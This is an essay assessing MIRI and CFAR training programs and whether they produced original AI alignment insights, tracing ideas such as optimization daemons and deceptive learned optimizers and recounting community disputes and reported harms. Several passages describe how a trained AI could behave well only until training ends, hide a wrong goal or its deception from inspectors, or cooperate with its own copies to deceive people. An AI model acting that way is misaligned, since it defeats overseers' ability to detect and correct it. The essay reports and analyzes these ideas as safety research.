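Hubinger described the origins of the work in a July 2020 interview on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*. He had read many of the Sequences around the time he started college. Later he ran the effective altruism club at Harvey Mudd College, met people from MIRI at a conference, and accepted a programming internship there. During the internship he went to the fellows program, where people were discussing "optimization daemons". He summed up the idea as the worry that training a model for some goal may not produce a model that is really trying to achieve it. He and some other participants decided to investigate, which led to the paper.

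Hubinger told The Inside View, another podcast, that Vladimir Mikulik was one of them. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Hubinger posted online under his username (evhub, 2019), lists him, Mikulik, Chris van Merwijk and Joar Skalse as equal contributors. Van Merwijk and Skalse were probably at the program too, though Hubinger didn't name them in either interview. The fifth author, Scott Garrabrant, had been a fellow in 2015 and was by then on MIRI's staff. The paper lists MIRI as a supporter of the research and names 13 people who gave comments, including Shlegeris and Paul Christiano.

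By Hubinger's own account, then, the basic problem reached the fellows through other people. It was also older than the program.

On December 31, 2003, Wei Dai, a programmer who took part in early online discussions of AI risk, asked on a mailing list why humans do not faithfully serve their genes. This was three years before the first of the Sequences. Evolution gave people desires that used to lead to children, and people then invented birth control. Dai suspected that a superintelligent AI would escape its built-in desires just as easily. He blamed ideas that spread faster than genes can adapt, so he proposed stopping AI systems from exchanging philosophy. In *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*, Dai later wrote that he had largely forgotten the message, and that the idea seemed new to him when he heard people discussing inner and outer alignment at a MIRI workshop.

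Dai guesses that MIRI reinvented the idea around 2016. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates an entry on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects, to about the same year. Yudkowsky wrote much of Arbital's material on alignment, and probably this entry too. Arbital's *Optimization daemons* starts from natural selection, which selected so strongly for reproduction that it eventually produced brains with aims of their own. An AI that improves some part of itself might also accidentally produce something with its own aims. In the entry's example, the part that takes over pursues something that used to correlate with the amount of free memory.

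The entry also lists four conditions, at least one of which should hold wherever an AI applies this kind of pressure. The pressure could be too weak to create a daemon, the part under pressure could be too simple to contain one, the AI could understand the danger well enough to avoid it, or the AI could create only helpers that share all its goals and safety properties. According to LessWrong Wiki, Jessica Taylor followed with two posts on daemons in February 2017, while she was at MIRI.

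The closest forerunner was Christiano's *Open question* (May 2018), published a few months before the fellows met. Christiano imagined searching for an algorithm that had made good predictions in the past. The search might find a daemon that predicts well because it has realized that only good predictors survive. Once conditions change, the daemon might use its "predictions" to pursue its own ends. The AI that waits for training to finish before going to the arrow follows almost the same logic.

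Christiano then asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon. He suspected not, because if a circuit has to work out whether it should predict well, a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and have the answer "yes" built in. One reader later credited the post with making the subject easier to study and prompting further research.

The fellows therefore didn't discover that trained systems might have goals of their own, or that such a system might behave well only for a while. They defined the problem in terms that people outside MIRI could use, separated it from the problem of choosing a good training goal, and analyzed which tasks and training methods make it more likely. They also explained how training might turn a wrong goal into a concealed one. And they argued that the talk of daemons they had heard was misleading, because it came from discussions of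 humans and evolution and made it easy to imagine a humanlike creature inside the machine.

That research is excellent, but most of it addresses problems that other people had already pointed out. The best candidate for a new discovery is the claim that more thorough training could make deception more likely, though the fellows started from a question that already contained part of the answer.

The program contributed by putting several able people in the same house and giving them time to argue about an unfinished idea. Hubinger was already an intern at MIRI and might have met the idea there anyway, but he might not have met his co-authors. He later showed some independence from the people who had taught him. In the 2020 interview, he said that he and many people at MIRI considered inner alignment the main obstacle to making systems built like current ones safe, but he was more hopeful than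 they were that somebody could solve it without finding a different way to build AI.

### An answer to MIRI's own question

"Logical Induction", published in September 2016, is MIRI's clearest mathematical success from this period. Garrabrant wrote it with Benson-Tilsen, also a 2015 fellow, and with Critch, Soares and Taylor.

MIRI's researchers could already produce guesses about unproved mathematics that respected logical relationships or guesses that followed observed patterns, but not guesses that did both. Garrabrant and his co-authors met both requirements by using an imaginary stock market.

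A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price serves as the statement's probability, so a price of 10 cents for "this digit of π is 7" means a probability of 0.1. The traders are computer programs that run reasonably fast. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. The market is a logical inductor if none of these traders can exploit it.

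This one condition covers both requirements. Suppose a computation can't output both 3 and 7, but shares in the two outcomes cost 60 cents each. A trader can sell one of each for $1.20 and never has to pay out more than $1, so it makes a guaranteed profit of at least 20 cents. If the market kept making such mistakes, the trader could make unlimited profits. So in the long run the prices must add up to no more than $1. The same reasoning applies to patterns. If the digit 3 turns up a tenth of the time and the market keeps charging 20 cents for it, a trader can profit by repeatedly selling those shares.

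The paper also gives an algorithm that produces such a market. It simulates a growing list of traders and sets prices so that none of them can exploit the market. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but it proves that a market can meet both requirements at once.

The market idea was original, since it replaced two separate rules with a single test that nobody at MIRI had thought to apply. But MIRI had posed the problem, so logical induction is strong evidence that the fellows program attracted people who could solve problems they were given, but very little evidence about whether they could find new ones.

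### The argument under *AGI Ruin*

Hubinger was also a main participant in the best-known dispute over whether anyone besides Yudkowsky could find such problems. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that nobody else had produced such a list, and Hubinger replied in the comments that this was "a ridiculously unfair criticism". He argued that every overview of AI safety reflects its author's choice of topics, so nobody else would have written this exact one. He was confident that he, Christiano, Richard Ngo or Garrabrant had already written about every core technical idea in the post. He matched most of the 36 technical points to earlier work, including about ten to the 2019 paper, and dismissed a few as answers to particular bad plans.

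He then chose three points at random and compared the texts. Point 14 is about dangers that first appear when an AI has a real chance to overthrow its programmers. The 2019 paper says that a deceptive AI might watch for such a chance, which is a good match. Point 15 is that a rapid gain in ability could break several safety measures at once, but Hubinger's quotation from Ngo covers only the rapid gain, as another commenter pointed out.

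The same commenter thought Hubinger was far from correct on point 32. Yudkowsky argues there that an AI good enough at imitating human writing must do some dangerous thinking of its own to work out what people would say. Hubinger had quoted a passage on whether imitation could make an AI useful enough to compete. On this small check, Hubinger was right about one of the three points and partly right about another. Others had covered much of the material, as he said, but his claim that they had covered "every core technical idea" was too strong.

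The comparison can't show who found the ideas. Many of the works Hubinger cited are from 2019 or later, and were written by people who knew Yudkowsky's writing. Yudkowsky joked that most people don't realize how much of the field is "myself wearing various trenchcoats". If someone learned an idea from him in 2016 and wrote it up in 2019, that would show they understood it, but not that they had found it themselves.

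Yudkowsky then asked Hubinger for difficulties that the list had left out, with "bonus points" for any that Yudkowsky hadn't invented. Hubinger gave five off the top of his head:

- Trainers can search for situations in which a model misbehaves, but they can't rule out deception this way. Some situations are easy for the model to recognize and very hard for its trainers to create.
- Even perfect tools for looking inside a finished model can't prove it safe unless the inspectors also know how it was trained, because the model might have hidden its deception with something like encryption.
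- No general method can look inside models and pick out those that will behave in a certain way.
- Trainers might favor fast or simple models to keep them honest, but that preference may not carry over if the model itself searches for other programs.
- A model that cares only about its current step could still deceive people if it cooperates with copies of itself.

These are serious objections to plans that people were pursuing in 2022, and Hubinger produced them on request in a comment. A company that relied on inspecting its models would want to hear the second one. The third has a gap, because it relies on Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no program can correctly answer every question of a certain kind about what other programs will do. But the theorem covers programs with unlimited memory, and somebody could in principle test a finite network on every possible input, though this would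 take impractically long. Hubinger added that inspectors might still check for some internal feature that guarantees good behavior.

Some of the five items on Hubinger's list also had precedents. In 2018, Christiano had already mentioned that cryptography might hide a daemon, and his question about small circuits was whether a preference for efficiency would keep daemons out. The list shows that Hubinger could extend known problems in useful directions, but it isn't clear how many of the five he was the first to notice.

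Yudkowsky encouraged him to turn the list into a post and keep going for as long as he could. But he added that he had been trying to list difficulties "more central than those", and that people could also benefit from reading a hundred less central ones. The distinction is fair, because a researcher can find a hundred small faults in a plan and miss the one that ruins it. But Yudkowsky didn't say how anyone could tell which difficulties are central. Another commenter suspected that people would disagree about this, and if Yudkowsky decides, his approval becomes the test again.

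A workable way to judge whether a difficulty is central would be to ask whether a plan could succeed while ignoring it. A company that relies on searching for misbehavior can't succeed if it ignores the limits of such searches, but those limits barely matter to a company that doesn't rely on them. A difficulty can therefore be central to the year's most popular plan but not to AI alignment as a whole.

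The LessWrong user Vaniver objected most sharply to counting the 2019 paper as a discovery. He admired it, but remembered it as having been "prompted" rather than written from scratch. He imagined Yudkowsky thinking that somebody had made daemons respectable enough to publish, but learning nothing new about alignment from the paper. Hubinger's account of the fellows program supports the claim that the paper was prompted. Yudkowsky's reaction is a guess, and it leaves out what the paper added to the discussion of daemons.

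Vaniver also doubted that Yudkowsky had worked everything out unprompted, since this didn't fit Yudkowsky's own account of his youth. Yudkowsky answered that he had started with almost no social prompting, though he granted that Hans Moravec, Eric Drexler, Vernor Vinge and others had told him the subject was important to look at.

Vinge and the others pointed Yudkowsky to a subject in which he then noticed particular dangers, whereas the people talking about daemons pointed Hubinger to a particular danger. Hubinger's hint was much bigger, so Yudkowsky can reasonably claim to have done something harder. But a standard that excluded every kind of prompting would exclude Yudkowsky too, and it would be a bad standard for a school, because a school's purpose is to point students to things.

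### People the programs didn't teach

If people found similar problems without attending any of the programs, the programs weren't necessary. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and five colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, is the obvious place to look. It uses a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because that is faster than going around it, or switch off its cameras so that it can't see any mess. It might stick a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out new methods, or bring habits it learned in an office to a factory where they are dangerous. Its owners also won't have time to check everything it does.

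"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" drew many machine learning researchers into the subject, but its six authors make a poor comparison group for workshop participants. They presented the paper partly as a survey, and earlier researchers had worked on several of the problems. One of the six was Christiano, a MIRI collaborator who had written a paper on logic with Yudkowsky and two others in 2013, so the group had access to MIRI's ideas even if the other five never attended a workshop. Nobody can confirm that they didn't, because there is no public record of who attended every workshop.

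Work that predates the programs offers a cleaner comparison, because the programs could not have influenced it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who start a machine they can't interrupt in time had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. He compared the danger to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay on the Outcome Pump makes the same argument in more detail.

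Dai's 2003 message also came before all four programs, but he says a text Yudkowsky published in 2001 probably influenced him, especially a section on what happens when an AI discovers that its programmers were wrong about something basic. Reading one difficult text is very different from spending three weeks in a house with MIRI's staff, but Dai's case still isn't evidence of what people find without Yudkowsky's influence.

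| Problem or result | Who described it | Program attended | Earlier hints | Prompted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine pursues the stated purpose instead of the intended one | Wiener, 1960 | None existed | Stories about magic | No |
| AI escapes its built-in goals, as humans escaped their genes' | Dai, 2003 | None existed | Yudkowsky's text of 2001 | Pointed to the subject |
| Five practical problems for a cleaning robot | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | None known; one had worked with MIRI | Earlier research on several | Partly a survey |
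| Probabilities for unproved mathematics | Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016 | Two at MSFP; one at a CFAR workshop | MIRI's research agenda | Yes, MIRI posed it |
| A predictor that behaves well only to survive | Christiano, 2018 | None known; had worked with MIRI | Daemon discussions | Partly |
| More training may hide a wrong goal | Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | At least three at MSFP | Daemon discussions; Christiano's post | Yes for the basic problem, less clearly for this part |
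| Five difficulties missing from *AGI Ruin* | Hubinger, 2022 | MSFP | Christiano's post, for some | Asked for a list, but not given the items |

The table suggests that the programs weren't necessary for finding important problems, since Wiener and Dai described some without them, but it can't show whether the programs helped. The cases are also famous ones, and people remember a warning mainly if it later looks important. Hundreds of participants and many more outsiders looked at alignment plans and found nothing anyone remembers, and nobody has counted them. Some discoveries may also be in MIRI's unpublished research or in posts from the fellows' writing days.

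Even a complete count would be hard to interpret. Suppose 100 people attended the fellows program over the years, and MIRI chose so well that, on average, two of them would have found an important new problem without it. By chance, the actual number would be zero about one time in seven, and five or more about one time in twenty. One or two finds would therefore be no evidence that the teaching worked, and even four could easily be luck. It would take at least five clear finds to make good selection and luck an unlikely explanation, and that assumes the guess of two is about right.

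A single clear case could refute the strongest form of Yudkowsky's pessimism, that nobody else can find new alignment problems. The 2019 paper comes close to being such a case. If the fellows kept dated notes from the summer of 2018, the notes could show whether they had read Christiano's post before they worked out how training might hide a wrong goal.

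## Explanations from staff and participants for what went wrong

Even if the programs deserve credit for the 2019 paper, they led to few discoveries for the number of people who attended, and some of their organizers have tried to explain why. Anna Salamon's most detailed attempt is *Comment reply* (2022), a post about why CFAR didn't get further in developing an art of rationality that helps with problems like AI risk. She calls it personal guesswork, but she ran many of the workshops, and most of her examples are her own mistakes, which makes them easier to believe than a defense would have been.

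### Classes that people liked

According to Salamon, staff kept a class in the curriculum if they felt convinced it was useful, if guests liked it and seemed changed by it, and if the staff liked the changes. Staff looked at some of these changes months or years later, but they didn't check nearly enough whether a class had helped anyone make lasting progress on a problem in the outside world.

She thinks self-help movements have had much the same problem since the 1960s. Instructors get rewarded the same day for teaching a class that guests enjoy, while checking whether a technique helps people do better research takes longer, may give a discouraging answer, and impresses nobody in the meantime. Popular classes therefore tend to displace tested ones, even when staff sincerely want tests.

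Salamon had hoped that guests' own goals would keep ineffective techniques out of the classes, since someone who wants a better career will notice if a technique doesn't help. But people can often feel that they are making progress on such a goal by becoming better at influencing others or motivating themselves. She contrasts doing science with being regarded as having done good science, which a technique can help with even if it does nothing for the science itself.

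Using a technique may also make people unable to judge it. Salamon has heard from several adults who decided as children never to get angry, often because they had an angry parent, and ended up cut off from their anger. Feeling angry might have helped them notice that something was wrong with the decision.

Her main example from CFAR is "internal double crux", in which a person holds a conversation between their explicit reasoning and their gut feeling until the two agree. She based it partly on how mathematicians read a textbook. They may accept that a proof is correct but keep questioning themselves until they see why the theorem has to be true. She took many people through a 90-minute version about whether AI risk is real. She also gave it a prominent place at AIRCS and MSFP, in significant part because it often seemed to persuade people to take AI risk seriously.

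She now suspects that the verbal side often won. She describes a man she calls Bob, who had burned out badly while working on AI safety. After a session with her, he was less worried about burning out again and went back to the work, but he burned out again about a year later. She has several similar stories, and thinks people often used the technique to talk themselves into something they already wanted to believe.

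This would be a serious side effect in a course on finding problems. The engineer who plans to have a copy of an AI check the original's code may have a faint sense that something is wrong, along with good arguments that everything is fine. A technique that helps her trust the arguments over that feeling would remove her only sign of the flaw.

If Salamon is right, CFAR's participants should have improved most in ways they could feel. Keys's survey fits this fairly well, since participants felt less stuck and more satisfied with their work but showed no change in their openness to ideas. However, the survey is limited evidence for Salamon's explanation because it mostly measured things participants could feel. Salamon also gives an exception that supports her explanation. Some programs for MIRI used a version of Focusing, a technique by the philosopher Eugene Gendlin for putting a vague sense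 of a problem into words. It gained standing at CFAR because it had helped with actual research. So staff could choose techniques by their results when they had researchers around to try them.

Several people who replied to Salamon thought she was too gloomy. One said the workshops had permanently increased their sense of agency, and another worried that readers would remember the post as "how CFAR failed". Salamon agreed that CFAR had done real good. She said guests had become more able to reflect and choose for at least four days, and often to a lesser extent for several months, and many had met people they were glad to meet. She also still thought several of the classes helped people think. A later assessment of the whole field, *Extreme rationality still not that great* (2026), finds few successes and doesn't recommend the techniques to people who don't naturally take to them.

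An academic suggested that CFAR should have given professors a ready-made college course, with handouts and exams. This might have solved part of the problem Salamon describes, because a professor outside CFAR wouldn't have cared whether the students thought CFAR was cool.

### Learning what the group thinks

In *Narrative Syncing* (2022), Salamon also describes a conversation she kept having at AIRCS, combining several participants into one she calls Alec. He asks her which careers would help with AI risk. She says she isn't sure, mentions a few places that are hiring, and suggests he work out his own view of how things could go well. Alec is annoyed and wonders why he signed up.

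In another version, she tells Alec to study machine learning and apply to AI safety organizations. He is content, but she feels vaguely dirty. She eventually concluded that he had been asking which careers would make her, MIRI and the wider community accept him as a committed member. If she had the conversation again, she would tell him openly that the group tries not to have an approved answer.

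She uses "narrative syncing" to mean making statements whose main purpose is to get a group to think or talk about something in the same way. A child who announces that the sand is lava is setting the rules of a game, and nobody is misled. Such statements cause problems when people mistake them for information. People may believe them on false grounds, and those who doubt them may keep quiet because disagreeing would look like breaking a rule. If everyone at a company says that copies make good monitors, and saying so is part of being on the team, the engineer will find it harder to ask whether it's true.

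One reader thought this confusion was uncommon, because someone who asks the members of a go club how to get stronger will get much the same advice whether they want to win games or fit in. That's true of go because the members have learned what works from thousands of games. Nobody at AIRCS had that kind of experience with careers in AI safety, so advice that helped someone fit in could easily be bad career advice.

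Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the 2015 fellow who later worked on logical induction, makes the more general case in *Dangers of deference* (TsviBT, 2023). He accepts that people have to defer a great deal, because others know more than they do about most things. But he argues that someone who has only borrowed an opinion lacks the details behind it, and so can't tell when new evidence should change it. They also have less reason to look for evidence, since they are going to defer anyway, and the members of a group that defers make the same mistakes.

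The last of these costs is easy to calculate. Suppose ten people review a plan with a serious flaw, and each has a 30% chance of noticing it. If they think independently, the chance that all ten miss it is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3%

If nine of them adopt the opinion of the tenth, the chance is 70%. The group still appears to contain ten people who approve of the plan.

A commenter on the essay said that when someone they trust is confident of a surprising view, they don't adopt it but make a note to investigate whatever that person investigated. This is a good compromise, and a teacher could reasonably ask students for this much deference.

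CFAR seems to have given guests who wanted to be invited back a reason to adopt MIRI's way of thinking. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon admits that she mainly thought guests worth her attention if they had "math/CS chops, plus thinking in MIRI-ish ways", or if they might donate, organize alumni or spread the community's culture. She was too tired to care much about guests who had practical skills or ways of doing research that the staff lacked. Other leaders judged people similarly, and she thinks this made the alumni community narrower.

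Participants were supposed to learn to voice half-formed doubts, but the staff weren't setting an example of independence either. At AIRCS, Salamon couldn't tell participants about MIRI's secret research, so she tried to show them in other ways that MIRI's people thought well. She avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks, and she often kept opinions to herself if they might look dumb, or if they went against MIRI's views and seemed likely to be wrong.

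Salamon had known about this danger. When CFAR turned to AI safety in 2016, she promised to improve people's reasoning instead of pushing conclusions. In her 2022 post, she says she said many of the right things but often chose techniques by whether they produced people who seemed likely to help with AI risk as she saw it. Another insider recalls telling dozens of newcomers between about 2016 and 2019 to stop trying so hard to defer, though any who stopped because a respected insider told them to would still not have been very independent.

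Outside the programs, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) argues that the wider community gives Yudkowsky's views more weight than his arguments justify. Its author decided to publish something after Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post, which presented humanity as almost certain to die soon and had a large impact despite containing few substantial arguments. That impact suggests too much deference, but readers may have reasonably treated the post as news that someone who had studied the subject for two decades had lost hope.

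If deference was the main problem, participants would have kept quiet about their disagreements and worked mostly on ideas MIRI already had. Milchior held back an objection at AIRCS, and the fellows' best-known work began with a worry that people at the program were already discussing. But MIRI also chose people who liked its questions, and they might have worked on them without any pressure to defer. Hubinger also came to disagree with many of his colleagues about how hopeful to be, so the pressure didn't work on everyone.

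### Teaching in an emergency

Salamon has said that she was scared about AI risk all the time during the old workshops. "I was in an emergency," she wrote in 2025. She tried to take an interest in the people in front of her, but she was also there to make progress on AI.

In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), she writes that whether an emergency justifies giving up normal life depends partly on how much time there is. Someone with five hours to solve a problem may sensibly skip a night's sleep, but someone with a year should sleep. It also depends on how well people know what to do. A person who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage might take a mind-numbing job with long hours, because they know exactly what the money will fix.

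She thought nobody knew in that way how to make AI safe. The most dangerous period could be two years away or more than thirty, and the plans for dealing with it were poor. She therefore thought people should protect things useful in many situations, such as wide scientific knowledge, practical skills, friendships and the energy to take an interest in something new. She kept meeting people who had burned themselves out on work that probably wasn't worth it, and many told her they had lost the ability to have serious hobbies or intellectual interests after joining the movement.

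Being in a hurry could explain a shortage of problem-finders, because people in a hurry tend to choose research that will predictably produce something and stop following up oddities that probably lead nowhere. In about 2008, Salamon and some others tried to guess what they would see if they succeeded in getting many people involved. By 2022, the money available for AI safety had roughly reached her highest hopes, but there were fewer people than she had hoped doing all sorts of science, engineering and even filmmaking while watching for clues about AI.

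Rob Bensinger of MIRI liked the essay but thought it pushed readers in one direction. Some people ask too little of themselves, he wrote, and need nearly the opposite advice. He also disliked the habit of treating ordinary life and the arrival of powerful AI as separate worlds, since parents who want their children to go to college have a practical reason to want nobody to build an AI that kills those children first. Salamon replied that she hadn't meant the essay as a rallying cry against burnout.

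Her evidence comes mostly from people she knew, and those who worked hard and kept their hobbies had less reason to tell her about it. But MIRI's history gives her view some support. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, recalls in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that leaders at both organizations came to expect human-level AI much sooner, and that MIRI then became very secretive. Researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, and an executive would connect people with similar projects. Soares thought secrecy helped people think freely, but it also kept colleagues from noticing mistakes in projects they had never heard of.

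Urgency can't be the whole explanation. Codebreakers in the Second World War were under enormous pressure and still had plenty of original ideas. They could also tell quickly when they were wrong, because the wrong key produced gibberish.

### Waiting years for an answer

Suppose a fellow at the 2018 program suspected that more thorough training might hide an AI's wrong goal. Some evidence came only seven years later, when Apollo Research and OpenAI published their 2025 experiment on covert actions, and the result still left room for argument. A fellow could make many predictions at once, but all the answers would arrive too late to improve the next year's predictions.

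In *Comment reply*, Salamon writes that she had expected fear of AI to keep the classes grounded, because people who want to survive should want techniques that work. It didn't, because it took too long to learn whether anything was helping. But staff could quickly see whether participants were moving into AI safety careers, admired the staff, or seemed likely to defer to MIRI. She thinks responding to these signals made her work worse.

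A commenter pointed out that CFAR had combined two subjects in which people rarely find out whether they are right, and that AI safety was the worse of the two. They also thought Berkeley was a bad place to do this because the Bay Area leads the world in producing attractive ideas and raising money for persuasion, so a school there gets plenty of feedback about what persuades people. Another commenter suggested that the training might take ten years to produce results, in which case students who seemed to improve quickly might mislead their teachers into making the course worse.

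Unlike the explanation about popular classes, this one implies that if slow feedback was the only obstacle, even honest teachers who cared nothing for popularity would have failed. It also implies that the programs should have done best on problems with quick answers. This fits the record, since MIRI's clearest success was in mathematics, where a counterexample can settle a question in an afternoon.

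But the lack of feedback was partly CFAR's choice. Staff could have tested participants on unpublished failures and given them the answers the same day. The test wouldn't have covered flaws that nobody knows about, but staff would have learned much more from it than from watching people change careers.

Salamon was still looking for a solution in 2025. In *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, she wrote admiringly about Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert where people experiment with their identities while trying to repair complicated electronics without spare parts. She wanted something similar at CFAR, so that people who had just changed how they think would soon notice if their thinking had become worse. Readers suggested woodcarving, pottery, and data puzzles with known answers, and some later programs have built exercises around quick feedback. Practical tasks like these would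 be a decent check on whether guests could still think clearly, but they couldn't show whether a guest's objection to an alignment plan was any good.

### Could the ability be too rare to teach?

Salamon's post grew out of a discussion with the LessWrong user gjm, who had listed possible reasons for CFAR's difficulties. The first was that training can't do much to fix whatever holds people back. Salamon said she would skip the suggestions that seemed wrong or irrelevant to her, and she did not address this one.

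Others have taken it more seriously. One of her commenters wondered whether the important part of CFAR's job had been to find the right people, and whether there just weren't many to find. Yudkowsky comes close to this view when he says he doesn't know how to train the ability and failed to replace himself, but that doesn't mean he believes nobody can teach it.

The case for selection starts with Wiener and Dai, who described important problems before the programs existed. The best participants had also shown their ability before they arrived. Garrabrant, for example, made progress on MIRI's problems while still a doctoral student. About 1,800 people took CFAR's longer courses, but it's hard to name one who couldn't find serious flaws beforehand and clearly could afterwards. Attempts to raise general intelligence by training have mostly failed, and noticing what everyone else has missed might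 depend on something similar.

One argument against this explanation is that nobody gave the teaching a fair trial. Three days of joint research is far too little time to learn even an established skill like the violin, and this skill has no agreed method or reliable test. The people who have the ability also seem to have learned it. Yudkowsky missed the central objection to his own plan in 2000 but saw it within three years, and he credits part of his later caution to reading about a dispute in biology. The study by Ma and colleagues suggests that scientists can pass on something like research judgment over several years. A theory that credits only selection would have to explain why their students did so much better than others who had seemed equally promising.

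Selection is also hard because it requires a test for the ability. If one applicant in 200 has the ability, and an interview passes 80% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't, then nine of 1,800 applicants would have it. The interview would pass about seven of them, along with about 90 people who don't have it. An interviewer who could do much better would probably know enough about what the ability consists of to start trying to teach it.

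If programs only select people who already have the ability, applicants randomly assigned to attend should find no more flaws than those assigned to stay at home. No one has done this experiment, so the record fits both selection and training. It also fits a mixture like the one Critch hoped for, in which training helps only the few people who already have most of what they need.

### Reports of harm

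Some people think the programs did harm, beyond failing to teach. CFAR now says that people with a history of mania, hypomania or psychosis should probably not come to a workshop, or should at least talk to a psychiatrist first. It also asks guests not to bring cannabis or other recreational drugs. It explains that workshops, like meditation retreats and even philosophy books, may trigger episodes in people prone to them.

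Salamon wrote in the comments on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* that she knew of two participants, out of about 1,800, who had a full manic or psychotic episode at a workshop or shortly afterwards. One of them had used cannabis that another guest had supplied without the staff's knowledge. Both may have had milder episodes before. For comparison, she knew of one such episode among people who had accepted a place but hadn't yet attended.

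These figures are too small to settle much. Suppose people waited eight weeks on average for their workshop, and "shortly afterwards" means within two weeks of its start. Those two weeks would then be a fifth of the total time. If workshops had no effect, there would still be about a one in ten chance that at least two of the three episodes fell in them. Salamon may also not have heard about every case, especially among people who had gone home.

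One commenter thought the community had been far too relaxed about psychosis. CFAR was trying to make people better at telling what is real, which people in psychosis can't do, so the commenter argued that a good workshop ought to protect those prone to it. Another replied that powerful tools can help experts and still break basic things for everyone else, as happens when people install Linux. The same person admitted that the community had often failed to meet the standards of a reasonably healthy scientific field, and said they would master the basics first if they tried again.

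Duncan Sabien, who wrote the CFAR handbook and worked there for three years until 2019, warned his friends and family against the new workshops. He wrote that he had directly observed certain staff who "did not reliably have the best interests of participants at heart". He said they had other aims, which they often didn't disclose, and he expected the problem to return. He also said it hadn't seemed to be a problem for "95+%" of participants. He didn't explain how he arrived at that figure, and it isn't a count of injuries. If it's roughly right, up to 90 of the 1,800 participants could have been affected in some way.

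Sabien said he couldn't be more specific, which makes his warning hard to check. Salamon denied it. She wrote that she had always felt a duty of care, and that when she had an aim such as recruiting for AI safety, she generally told the participant. A colleague who had worked on AIRCS supported her. They remembered that it could feel callous to have deep personal conversations with someone for several days and then decide fairly quickly, in a staff meeting, that the person hadn't made the cut. But they knew of no case in which staff had exploited or mistreated a participant, and asked anyone who did to come forward.

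Salamon's admissions are serious, though milder than Sabien's charge. She suspects that a number of people suffered damage to their skills or outlook that neither they nor the staff could easily see. She also says she harmed some people, mostly not participants in the ordinary workshops, by trying to reach parts of their minds that weren't ready for outside pressure. Many of these people were already afraid that their lives wouldn't matter unless they worked on AI safety.

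Taylor's 2021 post is more about MIRI and the people around it than about classes. She wrote it after a former employee of Leverage Research, another Bay Area organization, described being badly hurt there. Taylor argues that most of what people found shocking about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. In October 2017, a few months after she left MIRI, she had a psychotic break that involved psychedelic drugs and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She had come to believe that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world. She connects this with more than a year among people who encouraged her to think that even a blog post about when AI might arrive could help destroy the world.

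She also reported at least three other psychiatric hospitalizations in the immediate social circle and two suicides in the wider community. She noted that some of these people had never worked for MIRI or CFAR, so it was hard to hold the organizations responsible. She doesn't regret choosing MIRI over Google.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and well-known blogger in the community, replied that Taylor had left out the main cause. He blamed a circle around Michael Vassar, who had run MIRI years earlier and since become a harsh critic of it. He said the circle encouraged people to distrust society and take psychedelics, but admitted he had no hard evidence for all of this. After talking to Vassar, who disputed the account, Alexander added that they did agree that a cluster of related psychoses had occurred around 2017 in one part of the community, and that Vassar might not have been a central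 member of it.

Taylor's post had a score above 200 before Alexander commented. By the time she wrote her follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), the post's score had fallen to 61 and his comment's score was 382. His information was relevant, and readers may have had good reasons to change their minds. But many seem to have accepted a confident explanation from someone they respected before anyone had checked it.

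People on both sides of this dispute accept that several people in the same circles became seriously ill at about the same time, but nobody has established why. Former colleagues of Taylor's believed she was reporting her experiences honestly, but some remembered a much healthier place. Drugs, friends, overwork, fear of AI and earlier illness could all have contributed, and most of the people involved had several of these in their lives at once.

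Ozy Brennan, a journalist who belongs to the rationalist community, examined the most extreme cases in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Asterisk magazine, 2025). Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, two of which came to believe they were dealing with demons. The most notorious are the Zizians, some of whom protested against MIRI and CFAR at a CFAR event in 2019. A gun battle in Vermont between members of the group and the US Border Patrol left one member and one agent dead, according to Ian Leslie's newsletter The Ruffian.

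Half a dozen groups is a lot for a community this small, and a movement that teaches clear thinking should want to know why it has so many. But the Zizians had broken with CFAR's part of the community because they considered it corrupt, so CFAR's teaching doesn't easily explain what they did. Someone who badly wants to help save the world may well attend a CFAR workshop one year and join a much stranger group the next, but they might have joined that group without the workshop.

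## Later programs that taught differently

CFAR held almost no workshops in the five years after the pandemic began, while other organizations trained alignment researchers with methods that CFAR and MIRI had barely tried. One looked for people with unusual ideas, another paired each newcomer with a working researcher, and a few teachers built exercises around finding flaws. When CFAR came back in November 2025, it had changed too, mostly to remove the pressure and deference that Anna Salamon regretted.

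### CFAR without the emergency

According to CFAR's *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program*, the November workshop was its first ordinary workshop since 2022. The format hasn't changed, and roughly two-thirds of the classes are old, such as trigger-action plans and the inner simulator. The new third includes classes on where people get the energy for difficult work and on keeping a "surprise log." The log gives guests practice in noticing surprise, but only at their own actions and reactions.

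All the instructors now work part-time, and CFAR pays them by the hour. Salamon thinks this is healthier for them. She also thinks that people who don't depend on CFAR for their income and sense of purpose find it easier to ask whether it should change or close. Guests pay between $2,000 and $5,000, depending on their income, and can ask for a refund if, two weeks later, the workshop doesn't seem worth it.

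CFAR has dropped the focus on AI safety that it announced in 2016. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon writes that the workshops aren't designed to recruit people for AI safety or influence AI policy, and that her own motives are only partly related to AI safety. She hopes that guests who learn to rely on their own judgment will make the rationalist community less inclined to help AI companies.

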